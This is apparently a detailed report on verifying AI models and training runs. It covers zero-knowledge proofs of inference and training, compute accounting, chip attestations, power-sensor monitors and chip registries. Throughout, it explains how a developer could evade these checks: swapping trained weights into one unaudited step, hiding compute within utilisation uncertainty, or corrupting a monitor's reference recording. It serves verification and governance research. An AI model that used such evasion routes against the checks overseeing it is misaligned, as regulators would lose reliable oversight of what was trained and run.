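By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the integer model's most likely next token after the given text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. But ordinary replies don't pass an exact check. When the researchers compared 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point software with the integer model's most likely tokens, none matched at every position.

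According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original ranked different tokens as most likely at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If positions differed independently at the 6.8 percent rate, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 attempts. AI services also usually pick at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice.

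A provider can use a looser policy that accepts tokens the integer model ranks a little lower. But the verifier then learns only that the reply is plausible for the committed model, and another model might have written it. A provider can also cut a reply short, and the check will accept the truncated text as a complete reply.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, points out that integer versions can also leave an honest provider unable to produce a proof, because its floating-point answer differs from the integer one. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure reveals something about them. Song proposes leaving the floating-point software unchanged and proving only randomly chosen pieces of its computation, each within a tolerance for rounding.

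This proof requires less computation but is weaker. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation without any guarantee that the check would detect it. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, makes nearly every piece wrong. In his tests, proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. He says the argument that this version keeps its secrets hidden is still incomplete. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling, because they consider hundreds of seconds per query too slow for a commercial service.

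FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and it hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The time the prover takes could also leak information about the weights. Anthropic describes the code as a research prototype and doesn't plan to maintain it.

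The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean. In practice, customers would run a faster verifier written in C++, which the Lean proofs don't cover. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but a mistake in the C++ version could still cause it to accept a false proof. The prover isn't formally verified either. A mistake in it couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights.

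The proof's main limit for checking a compute threshold is that it covers only inference. It can show that a service uses a particular set of weights, which would help a regulator confirm that the model on sale is the one a developer declared. It can't show how much compute was used to train those weights, which could have come from training on 4 trillion tokens or 15.6 trillion.

### Half a million times, or 72 times

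A 2025 estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times across all the tests and 94 times at the heaviest load. The 2025 estimate is more than 5,000 times as high as either figure.

Some of this gap reflects real progress. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds, roughly 5,700 times faster. If VerInf ran on one similar GPU, its overhead was about 4 to 5 × 10^5, close to the 2025 estimate.

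But an overhead also depends on what the proving time is compared with. FlashProve's figure compares the GPU time for proving with the GPU time that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, needed to process the same text as a prompt on eight H100s using 8-bit numbers. Generating a reply takes much more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, whose tokens can all be processed at once, so the overhead would be smaller if measured against a whole conversation. For training, prompt processing is the better comparison because training also processes many tokens at once.

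Solberg's overhead of 41 to 50 times compares proving with running the same integer model in his own software. It excludes any slowdown from a provider's switch to the integer version. An A100 at 40 percent utilisation would need a little under half a second to process 2,048 tokens with a model of 13 billion parameters. zkLLM's proof takes almost 15 minutes, around 2,000 times as long, so even in 2024 not every system had an overhead near half a million times.

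The calculated slowdown can depend even more on the hardware used to run the model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 paper that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on a single CPU core. Running the model takes about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token. A core that performs 5 × 10^10 operations per second does this in 0.32 seconds, so proving takes about 470 times as long as running the model. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation needs only 0.00004 seconds, which raises the ratio to almost four million.

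Attestable, a start-up, reports proving 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but hasn't released its code. According to noze, Attestable also hasn't named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether its proofs are sound.

### Why training is harder to prove

Inference requires only a forward pass through the model. A proof of training must also cover the backward pass, which brings the total arithmetic to about three times that of inference.

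The optimiser then updates the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore requires 405 billion square roots and as many divisions at every training step, all of which need lookups or extra equations in the proof.

The new weights also need a new commitment. In inference the weights never change, so one 39-minute FlashProve commitment can be used for millions of requests. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens, with 16 million in each step, takes 975,000 steps. Repeating a 39-minute commitment after every step would take 72 years on one machine.

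Each training step also starts from the result of the previous one. The developer could prove many steps in parallel after the run, but it would need the weights and running averages from each of them. Saving all 975,000 copies, at 4.9 terabytes each, would take about 4.8 million terabytes, so the developer would have to save only some and recalculate the others.

Integer arithmetic is harder to use in training than in inference because most weight updates are tiny. If a developer stores weights as multiples of 1/256, an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero, and the weight never changes however many such updates follow. A proof of training needs more precise numbers or a more careful rounding rule, and both require more computation.

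Published proofs of training cover much smaller tasks than a frontier run. zkDL took less than a second to prove each training step of a simple network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen (2024) merges the proof of each step with those of all earlier steps, so the verifier receives one small proof at the end. It needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 975,000 steps would take about 28 years, even though the network is about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

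VeriLoRA (2025) handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the prover avoids much of the work of updating and committing to them. The method does not help verify the original training run, which accounts for most of the compute.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how well the finished model scores on test texts, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The proof could support a claim about what the model can do, but the score doesn't show how many operations the developer used to train it.

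## A zero-knowledge proof for a whole training run

Proving every step of a frontier training run would take a developer decades. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer commit to every step but prove only small parts, which the verifier picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. Both figures are projections, and nobody has built the system.

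### From the first commitment to the last challenge

The protocol covers the pretraining of dense models. Pretraining is the long main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

The developer starts by writing a training specification, which describes one complete training step in a form that a program can read. It lists the operations and dimensions of each layer, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the messages that servers exchange, and the random seed that decides which texts go into each batch. The specification stays private. The protocol then runs as follows:

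1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the specification, the dataset, the initial weights and any limits it promises to keep. The verifier commits to a secret random seed.
2. The verifier picks random texts from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from the initial weights, and proves that this step followed the specification. This is the genesis proof.
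3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, so that it can't insert or replace one later. Network taps hash the traffic between servers.
4. The verifier signs the end of the chain and only then reveals its seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The developer reloads the weights from each chosen step, repeats the computation on its own GPUs, and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the published roots. These are the step proofs.

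The protocol also has a third type of proof, the ex-ante attestation, which holds the developer to a promise it made before training. For example, the developer could promise to stay below a certain number of FLOP, and each step proof would then check that it had kept that promise.

The tiny model in the last section had inputs of 4 and 1, weights of 2 and −3, and an output of 5. Suppose one server calculates this output and sends it to another, and the verifier's seed selects it for checking. The developer has to prove that:

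- 4 and 1 are in the inputs it committed to for that step
- 2 and −3 are in the weights it committed to
- 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5, and 5 is in the outputs it committed to
- the same 5 appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed

The verifier sees the roots and a "pass", but none of the numbers. Without the tap, the developer could invent consistent numbers for a training run that never happened, while its chips did something else.

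The developer makes the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program is a public checker that does no training itself. It reads the model's dimensions from the private specification, so the same checker works for any dense model. The developer can merge many proofs into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can verify in milliseconds.

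### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

Most earlier systems prove an integer version of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this inadequate for training, because the verifier wants to know what the GPUs actually did. Their checker therefore has circuits that represent floating-point operations using integers.

BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, normally stores a number as a sign, a whole number from 128 to 255, and a power of two. For example, 1.5 is 192 × 2^−7 and 1.25 is 160 × 2^−7. To multiply them, the checker multiplies the whole numbers and adds the exponents:

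192 × 160 = 30,720

(−7) + (−7) = −14

30,720 × 2^−14 = 1.875

The GPU then adds this product to a running sum in a 32-bit format. Suppose the sum so far is 16,777,216. The exact result would be 16,777,217.875, but at this size the format can hold only even numbers, so the GPU stores 16,777,218. The proof has to show that this is the nearest number the format can hold. The exact result would fail the check, because a GPU can't have produced it.

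Other operations need their own circuits. An activation function, which a model applies to single numbers between matrix products, is easy to prove because a lookup table can list all 65,536 possible BF16 values. Square roots, divisions and exponentials take more work but make up less than 1 percent of the proof.

Freivalds' check can't speed up checking the matrix products here. It groups the additions differently from the GPU, so the rounding differs and an honest result could fail. The checker instead recalculates individual entries of the product. One matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, for a text of 2,048 tokens, has about 34 million entries. Checking them all would take about 5 × 10^13 equations, but checking 4,605 of them takes 7 × 10^9.

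These figures assume that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 and plan to measure the actual number. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proofs of training for decision-tree models, says a single floating-point addition or multiplication takes hundreds to thousands of equations. That figure comes from an earlier method that describes each operation bit by bit, so a more specialised circuit may need fewer. If the true number were 1,000, the proofs would take about 11 times as much computation as planned.

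The circuits also have to match the chip exactly, and each type of GPU currently needs circuits designed by hand. The proposal covers 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers would need further circuits.

### The running FLOP counter

To enforce a compute limit, the developer publishes a maximum before training. Each step proof calculates the FLOP in one step from the private specification, adds them to the total so far, and checks the new total:

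F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t

F(t) ≤ maximum

If Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16 million tokens per step, each step would take

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the run would reach it after about 257,000 of its 975,000 steps, and the developer couldn't make a valid proof for any later step.

Only the chosen steps get a proof, however, so there is no continuous series of proofs to establish the running total of compute. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the checker can multiply that amount by the step number, which it can read from the chain. A developer that changes the batch size during training would have to include the changes in its specification.

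The counter relies on the specification instead of measuring the chips, so a false claim about utilisation can't affect it. But the total is correct only if the steps match the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list several ways to hide compute and explain how a verifier could detect each one.

| What the developer hides | What exposes it | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | The weights have the wrong positions in the Merkle tree | One opening of a weight in the genesis proof |
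| More layers | The final result and gradients don't match the declared layers, and the servers exchange more data | One challenge |
| More training data | Some steps use texts that aren't in the committed dataset | Usually a few random checks |
| More steps | The taps record more exchanges than the declared steps require | One comparison of two counts |

Suppose the developer from the first section declares a dataset of 4 trillion tokens but trains on 15.6 trillion. About 74 percent of its steps would use undeclared text, so four random checks would catch it 99.6 percent of the time. If it trained on only 10 percent more data than it declared, the verifier would need 49 checks for a 99 percent chance of catching it. The developer could instead train on the declared 4 trillion tokens almost four times. Every text would be in the declared dataset, but the taps would record almost four times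 as many exchanges as the developer had declared.

A few checks of this kind would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run. This is much less than the cost of a general audit of whether the developer followed its specification, because a large excess of compute is hard to hide in the declared run.

### What the verifier can still infer

The specification stays hidden, but the published roots reveal the number of layers. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier could otherwise infer only the model's approximate scale, for example from the storage it needs or from legal filings.

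That seems too optimistic, because their running total is public. From its value at two known steps, a verifier can calculate the FLOP per step. If it also guesses that each step covers 16 million tokens, it can work out the size of the model:

(3.9 × 10^19) / (6 × 16 × 10^6) ≈ 406 billion parameters

The developer could probably avoid this by hiding the total inside the proof and revealing only that it is below the maximum. The number of steps and the amount of traffic between servers would still be public. The traffic grows with the size of the model, and the verifier needs to see it to detect undeclared layers.

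The taps are a more serious risk. Servers often send each other parts of the weights during training, and in the strongest version of the design the verifier owns the taps that read this traffic. The formal analysis assumes that the tap shares a secret key with the developer and keeps it from the verifier, so it doesn't cover a compromised tap. The optical splitters in Cankaya's design might let a developer check what the taps send out, but the splitters would have to work with much faster links.

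### When a rare deviation matters

Checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix will almost certainly reveal an error if 1 percent of the matrix's entries are wrong, but it may miss errors that are much rarer.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that all 4,605 checks miss them |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10^−20 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

This weakness hardly matters for a compute limit, because changing 0.01 percent of the entries in a matrix doesn't make a model larger or its training longer. A developer that wants to exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP by a tenth has to do another 10^24 operations, and within the declared run these would show up as a larger model, more data or more steps. Rare deviations matter more for rules about the content of training data. If a rule bans certain biological sequences, a few forbidden texts among billions could break it.

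The chance that an audit misses every false step can be much higher than 10^−20. If 1 percent of the steps are false, an audit of 1,000 steps has a 4.3 × 10^−5 chance of missing them all. If just one of 975,000 steps is false, the same audit has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

One false step could defeat a compute limit. The developer could train a model for months on undeclared chips, then copy its weights into the declared run between two steps. Every other step would be genuine, and the counter would miss the hidden training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that one well-chosen false step would probably escape detection, and mention proving every step as a possible upgrade. At their estimate of $14,000 for a full proof of one step, proving 975,000 steps would cost almost $14 billion. It might be cheaper to check a few weights at every step, since a swap would change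 nearly all of them, but they don't estimate what that would cost.

The developer could also make the swap before training begins, because the genesis proof doesn't show that the initial weights were random numbers. Another planned upgrade would check where the initial weights came from. This check should be easier to add than a proof of every step, but the parties would first have to agree on an exact method for generating the random numbers, down to the rounding.

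### The estimated overhead

The estimate of 2 to 10 percent is for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Part | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software |
| Making the proofs | About 0.33% | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
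| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

The proof budget covers 10,000 checks of a single operation, 500 checks of part of a layer, 100 checks of six layers in a row, and 10 checks of a complete step. Together, these would cost $326,000. This audit is much lighter than the one with a miss probability of 4.3 × 10^−5, which examines 1,000 steps. Proving all 1,000 steps in full would cost the developer $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget.

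The "complete step" in this calculation also contains only 2,048 tokens. A step with 16 million tokens consists of about 7,800 such pieces, whose results the GPUs add together. The verifier could check one random piece and then the addition, but the budget doesn't appear to include the addition.

Proving one piece would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. The training computation it covers takes the equivalent of about 12 seconds on one GPU at 40 percent utilisation. The proof therefore takes about two million times as much GPU time as the training it covers, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. This is worse than the 500,000-fold overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set out to improve on. Their total is so low only because the developer proves such a small part of the run.

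Making the computation deterministic adds the most overhead. In tests, it slowed training by 1.6 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent for 4,096 and 8.2 percent for 8,192. Most of the delay came from the backward pass of attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones. Longer texts would presumably slow training further, and the estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model assumes that determinism would slow it no more than it slowed the small model.

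Newer work suggests this problem may be solvable. *FoldAttention* (2026) describes a deterministic version of attention with which a complete training step of a 1-billion-parameter model took within 0.5 percent of the time it takes with ordinary software. Three training runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. DeepSeek's deterministic software also covers training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), although in most cases the company had to give up a common way of speeding up long sums. A proof would still need circuits that match the arithmetic of whichever version the developer uses.

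Tensor parallelism could add more overhead. It splits the work of each layer among the GPUs in a server, which then add up their partial results. Developers usually need it for very large models, but the tests on the 7-billion-parameter model didn't include it. For large messages, the two deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tried reduced transfer speed by 64 and 89 percent. They say in one place that even the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to training time, and in another that the effect is probably small because GPUs can calculate during the transfers. If it did add 6 to 10 percent, the total overhead would be about 8 to 20 percent. They propose a custom routine with a fixed order of addition to recover most of the lost speed, but haven't built it.

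The storage estimate also has a timing problem. At about six seconds per step, 100 steps take ten minutes. The verifier would have to reveal its choices before the developer deleted the weights, or the developer would have to recreate them by repeating training exactly from an older snapshot. The proposal includes a version that divides the run into short windows, each with its own secret seed. This seems workable, but the verifier's systems would have to respond reliably day and night for the whole run.

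### Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and several sites

The design leaves out much of what frontier developers now do. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs in the same server.

A mixture-of-experts model chooses which separate groups of parameters, called experts, to use for each token. The developer would have to commit at every step to the parameters each token used and prove that the model chose them correctly. If each token used eight experts, the proof of one output would have to cover all eight. The choices also change which data pass between servers, so the verifier would find it harder to match the traffic to the model's calculations.

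For reinforcement learning, a proof would have to show that the declared model generated the examples it trained on and that the developer calculated the rewards correctly. A FLOP counter that left out reinforcement learning could be misleading. If pretraining took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10^24, counting only pretraining would put the run below 10^25, although the total was 1.1 × 10^25.

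Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that dense pretraining is the simplest case and still the largest single use of training compute. Every later version of a model starts from a pretrained one, so a verifier can't trust the later stages without checking pretraining. They argue that the missing cases need additions to the protocol, not a new design. For reinforcement learning, they would start with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can mark the answers. This order makes sense for research, but a regulator using the first version could check only dense models, which fewer frontier developers now train.

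### Thirteen open problems

The proposal lists the work that remains before anyone could use the system.

| Problem | Target or difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1. Find a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products | Could make proofs 10 to 100 times cheaper |
| 2. Simplify the circuit for multiplication and addition | 30 to 50 equations instead of about 90 |
| 3. Prove backpropagation | A language model with at least 1 million parameters, matching the GPU exactly |
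| 4. Make attention deterministic | Under 5 percent overhead for texts of 8,000 tokens or more |
| 5. Support different types of chip | Generate each chip's circuits from a short description |
| 6. Build an open network tap | At least 400 gigabits per second |
| 7. Match network traffic to the model's calculations | Needs a stable message format |
| 8. Observe traffic inside a server | Taps can't see it |
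| 9. Distinguish hardware errors from cheating | Needs data on how real chips fail |
| 10. Cover mixture-of-experts models | Includes the choice of experts |
| 11. Cover reinforcement learning | Includes the generated examples and rewards |
| 12. Cover several data centres | Different parties may control the links |
| 13. Translate training code into a specification | Must reject code it can't translate |

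Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider backpropagation, the backward pass of training, the greatest risk. Their claim that nobody has proved it for a model with a million parameters or more is too broad, because zkDL and Kaizen did so for image networks with about 10 million parameters, using integers. Nobody has shown a proof for a language model that matches the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly.

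There is some reason for optimism, because the checker can use the same circuits for each matrix product in the forward pass and the two it leads to in the backward pass. But nobody has yet run the whole calculation through a zkVM. If doing so revealed a fundamental obstacle, the three researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol.

Matching the network traffic to the calculations may be nearly as important. When GPUs on different servers add up their results, the cables carry partial sums in a format that depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software, so the verifier has to know which bytes belong to which number. The proposal suggests a modified version of the software, an extra program that writes each message in a standard form, or a special mode supplied by Nvidia. The special mode would need the least maintenance by others, but it depends on Nvidia's cooperation.

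Hardware errors could cause disputes even if everything else works. GPUs occasionally make mistakes without reporting them, and a run of 10 million GPU-hours might include 100 to 1,000 such errors. With 1,000 errors, an audit of 1,000 steps out of 975,000 would include about one affected step on average. If the check covered the damaged numbers, an honest developer would fail the audit.

### The timetable and work since June

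Thirty-six months from June 2026 is mid-2029. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast this with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips, but their plan also needs some new hardware. The network tap has to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more, and they want an open design that outsiders can inspect. As a stopgap, they suggest programmable network cards that attest to their own software. This would make the timetable more realistic, but the verifier would have to trust the maker of the cards.

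They say the 36-month timetable depends on coordinated progress in cryptography, hardware and machine learning. With so many problems unsolved, it looks more like a target for a well-funded programme than a forecast.

No independent team appears to have published a detailed test of the proposal. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the three researchers asked for about $8,000 a month for further theoretical work, and a funder has approved the grant. According to the request, prototypes are still to come, and the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols with too much overhead, or efficient ones that someone can attack. This is much more cautious than the original paper's title.

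Other research on proofs of training has mostly focused on smaller tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview from November, calls fine-tuning methods like LoRA the natural place to start. Liang and colleagues test only the finished model, and their method makes its architecture public.

Cankaya questions whether a verified FLOP total would be enough for a treaty, because it wouldn't show whether a state used a banned model or put an approved one to a forbidden use. He wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips did. In his design, zero-knowledge proofs are only "plan B", a possible replacement for the three air-gapped clusters once the proofs are good enough. Both methods check random samples of records that the developer committed to earlier, so developers could start making and storing those records before the proofs are ready, and a verifier could ask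 for proofs later.

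## Finding computation that nobody declared

Even if researchers solved all thirteen of those problems, a proof would cover only a run the developer had declared. Attestations and re-executed samples have the same limit. To find undeclared work, a verifier has to start from the chips and calculate what else they could have done.

### Capacity minus everything explained

This is compute accounting. For a known group of chips over a fixed period,

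hidden work ≤ capacity − declared work − justified idle time

Capacity minus declared work and justified idle time gives an upper bound on hidden work. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and the length of the period. Declared work counts only if the verifier can check it. Idle time is justified if the chip demonstrably did nothing, perhaps because it was broken or had no customer, and is converted to FLOP at the chip's top speed. The true amount of hidden work may be zero. The verifier tries to make the bound too small to matter.

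Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, whose operator seems to have explained everything but has really used 1 percent of the capacity for something else:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

(Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days.) A draft treaty from MIRI sets its "strict threshold" at 10^24 FLOP. The same hidden chips would need more than three years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the building held 100,000 chips, though, 1 percent of them would reach it in 116 days.

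### What a percentage point of utilisation is worth

An error of 1 percent is much smaller than the usual uncertainty about utilisation. In 116 days, the 10,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP at top speed. If the operator says they ran continuously at 40 percent utilisation, the declared work is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That leaves 6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is six times the European threshold, although waiting for data may account for all of it.

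The verifier can reduce this gap by finding out how fast the declared work could really have run. Suppose the operator's software actually reaches 42 percent. The chips could then have finished the declared work early and used the spare time for

(0.42 − 0.40) × 10^26 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Each percentage point of uncertainty about utilisation therefore corresponds to 10^24 FLOP over this period, as much as all the hidden work in Gloria Z's example. The next table shows how long a dishonest operator would need to reach each limit.

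| Doubt about utilisation | 10,000 chips, 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 116 days | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 5 percentage points | 23 days | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10 percentage points | 12 days | 116 days | 12 days |

Even an audit with the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope for may not be precise enough for the largest companies. A company with 100,000 of these chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 48 days using 6 percent of the chips' time at 40 percent utilisation.

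Gloria Z suggests catching operators who overstate the resources a job needed by re-running the job and timing it. This works less well if the operator declares software that really is slow. The verifier could accept only the time that well-written software would need, but then an honest company with inefficient software would appear to have hidden something.

### Evidence from the chips and cables

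A verifier can tighten the bound by requiring regular attestations from every chip on the site, comparing them with a list of the chips delivered there, and asking about any chip without a report. These checks still don't address a second virtual machine running on an attested chip. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring the whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan".

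Memory challenges could help close this gap. The operator declares that a chip holds a certain model, and the verifier sends a random number and asks for the result of a calculation that uses the weights. The chip has to answer within a strict time limit. An Nvidia H100 can read all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about 24 milliseconds. If the chip had to fetch the weights from elsewhere at the 55 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured on a newer GPU, the answer would take about a second and a half. The verifier's equipment would have to be close to the chip so that network delays didn't hide the difference.

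The verifier can also fill the rest of the memory with random data and include this in the challenge, which leaves no room for another program. But if the challenges left even 5 gigabytes unchecked on each of 10,000 chips, the gaps would total 50 terabytes, about ten times the memory needed to store the weights and running averages of a 405-billion-parameter model during training. Training in such small fragments would be slow and would need a lot of communication, which the verifier could look for separately.

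Traffic volume may be the more useful measurement, because large training runs need many machines to work together. Two servers training a model with 10 billion parameters might exchange 20 gigabytes of updates at each step, about as much data as 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some newer methods exchange updates far less often, but a verifier that could rule out any cooperation between servers would have a very tight bound, because a server with eight of these chips would need almost ten years at 40 percent utilisation to reach 10^24 FLOP. Newer racks, which connect 72 GPUs directly, weaken this argument. One rack would need about 13 months with chips of the same speed, and less in practice because its chips are much faster.

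Counters on the chip would measure activity more directly. But Gloria Z points to CounterSEVeillance, an attack that used such counters to extract secrets from a protected virtual machine. Measurements from outside the chip probably reveal less, though Gloria Z isn't sure how detailed they can become before they also expose secrets.

None of these signals has to be conclusive, because an operator that falsified its declarations would need a false story consistent with the memory challenges, the network traffic and the electricity use.

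### A sensor on the power cable

Some of the best recent experimental evidence in this area comes from measuring electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current flowing to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and needs no electrical connection to it. The recordings cover 23.4 hours in which the GPU was idle, training a model or answering requests.

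Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only, in this case idling and inference. The model flags anything that doesn't resemble permitted work, so the verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden training or a list of ways to disguise it. This matters because a cheater might invent a new disguise. Kimpson tested ordinary training and training hidden by five evasion strategies. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recording that contained training.

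He also ran the model as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honestly declared work.

At the same rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A verifier could ignore brief alarms and investigate only those that persist or recur, because a run that takes months would be detectable for more than a few seconds. It could also measure a whole rack at once, but one GPU's training would then be a small part of a large and varied signal.

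The monitor also depends on a reference recording that covers all permitted activity and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training, and no false alarms during declared work would alert the inspector.

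The verifier would therefore need to control what the GPU runs during the recording, or check it by re-running it. This should be easier than supervising months of work, but the verifier might have to do it again whenever the operator introduced a new model or changed its software, since the monitor flags anything unfamiliar.

Kimpson's 23.4 hours are also a tiny sample next to the 26 million GPU-hours of the imaginary run on 16,000 chips. The result justifies testing the method on full racks against people trying to defeat it, but it doesn't yet show that a regulator could rely on the method. The monitor detects whether a GPU is training rather than how much it has trained, so it suits a site that has promised not to train at all.

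### Chips that are on nobody's list

All of this evidence concerns chips the verifier knows about. If a state keeps 10,000 chips in an unreported building, nobody requests attestations from them and no tap records their traffic. Cryptography can show that a message is genuine or a calculation is correct, but it can't make an unknown machine send a message. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) notes the same limitation in the systems Lucid Computing and Amodo are building.

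A chip registry would apply compute accounting to hardware. The verifier starts with the number of chips that factories have made and subtracts those it can locate and those verifiably destroyed. The remainder is the largest number that could be in hidden data centres. If 1 percent of a million chips are missing, those 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation.

The most developed proposal for such a registry is part of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes its rules. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips, and the data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would also publish basic information, such as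 the size of their training runs.

Critics of the plan called this Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, with inspections and registered factories and pharmacies, and that a month's supply still costs only $14. The blog guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is a fair answer to the charge of tyranny, but weaker evidence that a registry would be accurate enough. Some controlled drugs reach the black market, and a country can tolerate some missing pills more easily than a verifier can tolerate 10,000 missing chips.

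Export controls give some idea of how chips end up where they shouldn't. US rules allow Nvidia to sell its best chips only to approved companies, yet B300 GPUs recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The article describes a new US Bureau of Industry and Security rule that also restricts renting out such chips remotely from data centres in other countries.

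Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would direct the bureau to require a way of tracking the location of exported chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it. The requirement would not help locate chips already sold without tracking, and a treaty partner may see it as a threat. Free Times traces part of China's distrust to 2025, when Nvidia faced a rebuke after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and switching them off remotely. An American registry would also miss the chips that China makes for itself, so a complete one would need Chinese cooperation.

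### Inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is much less conspicuous. The GPUs draw up to 7 megawatts, and the other equipment might double that, which is no more than many factories use. Satellite images can help find the largest sites, but a cluster of this size would be hard to pick out in an industrial area.

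*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size in advance. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures didn't match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, in which inspectors visit a site under rules that limit what they see.

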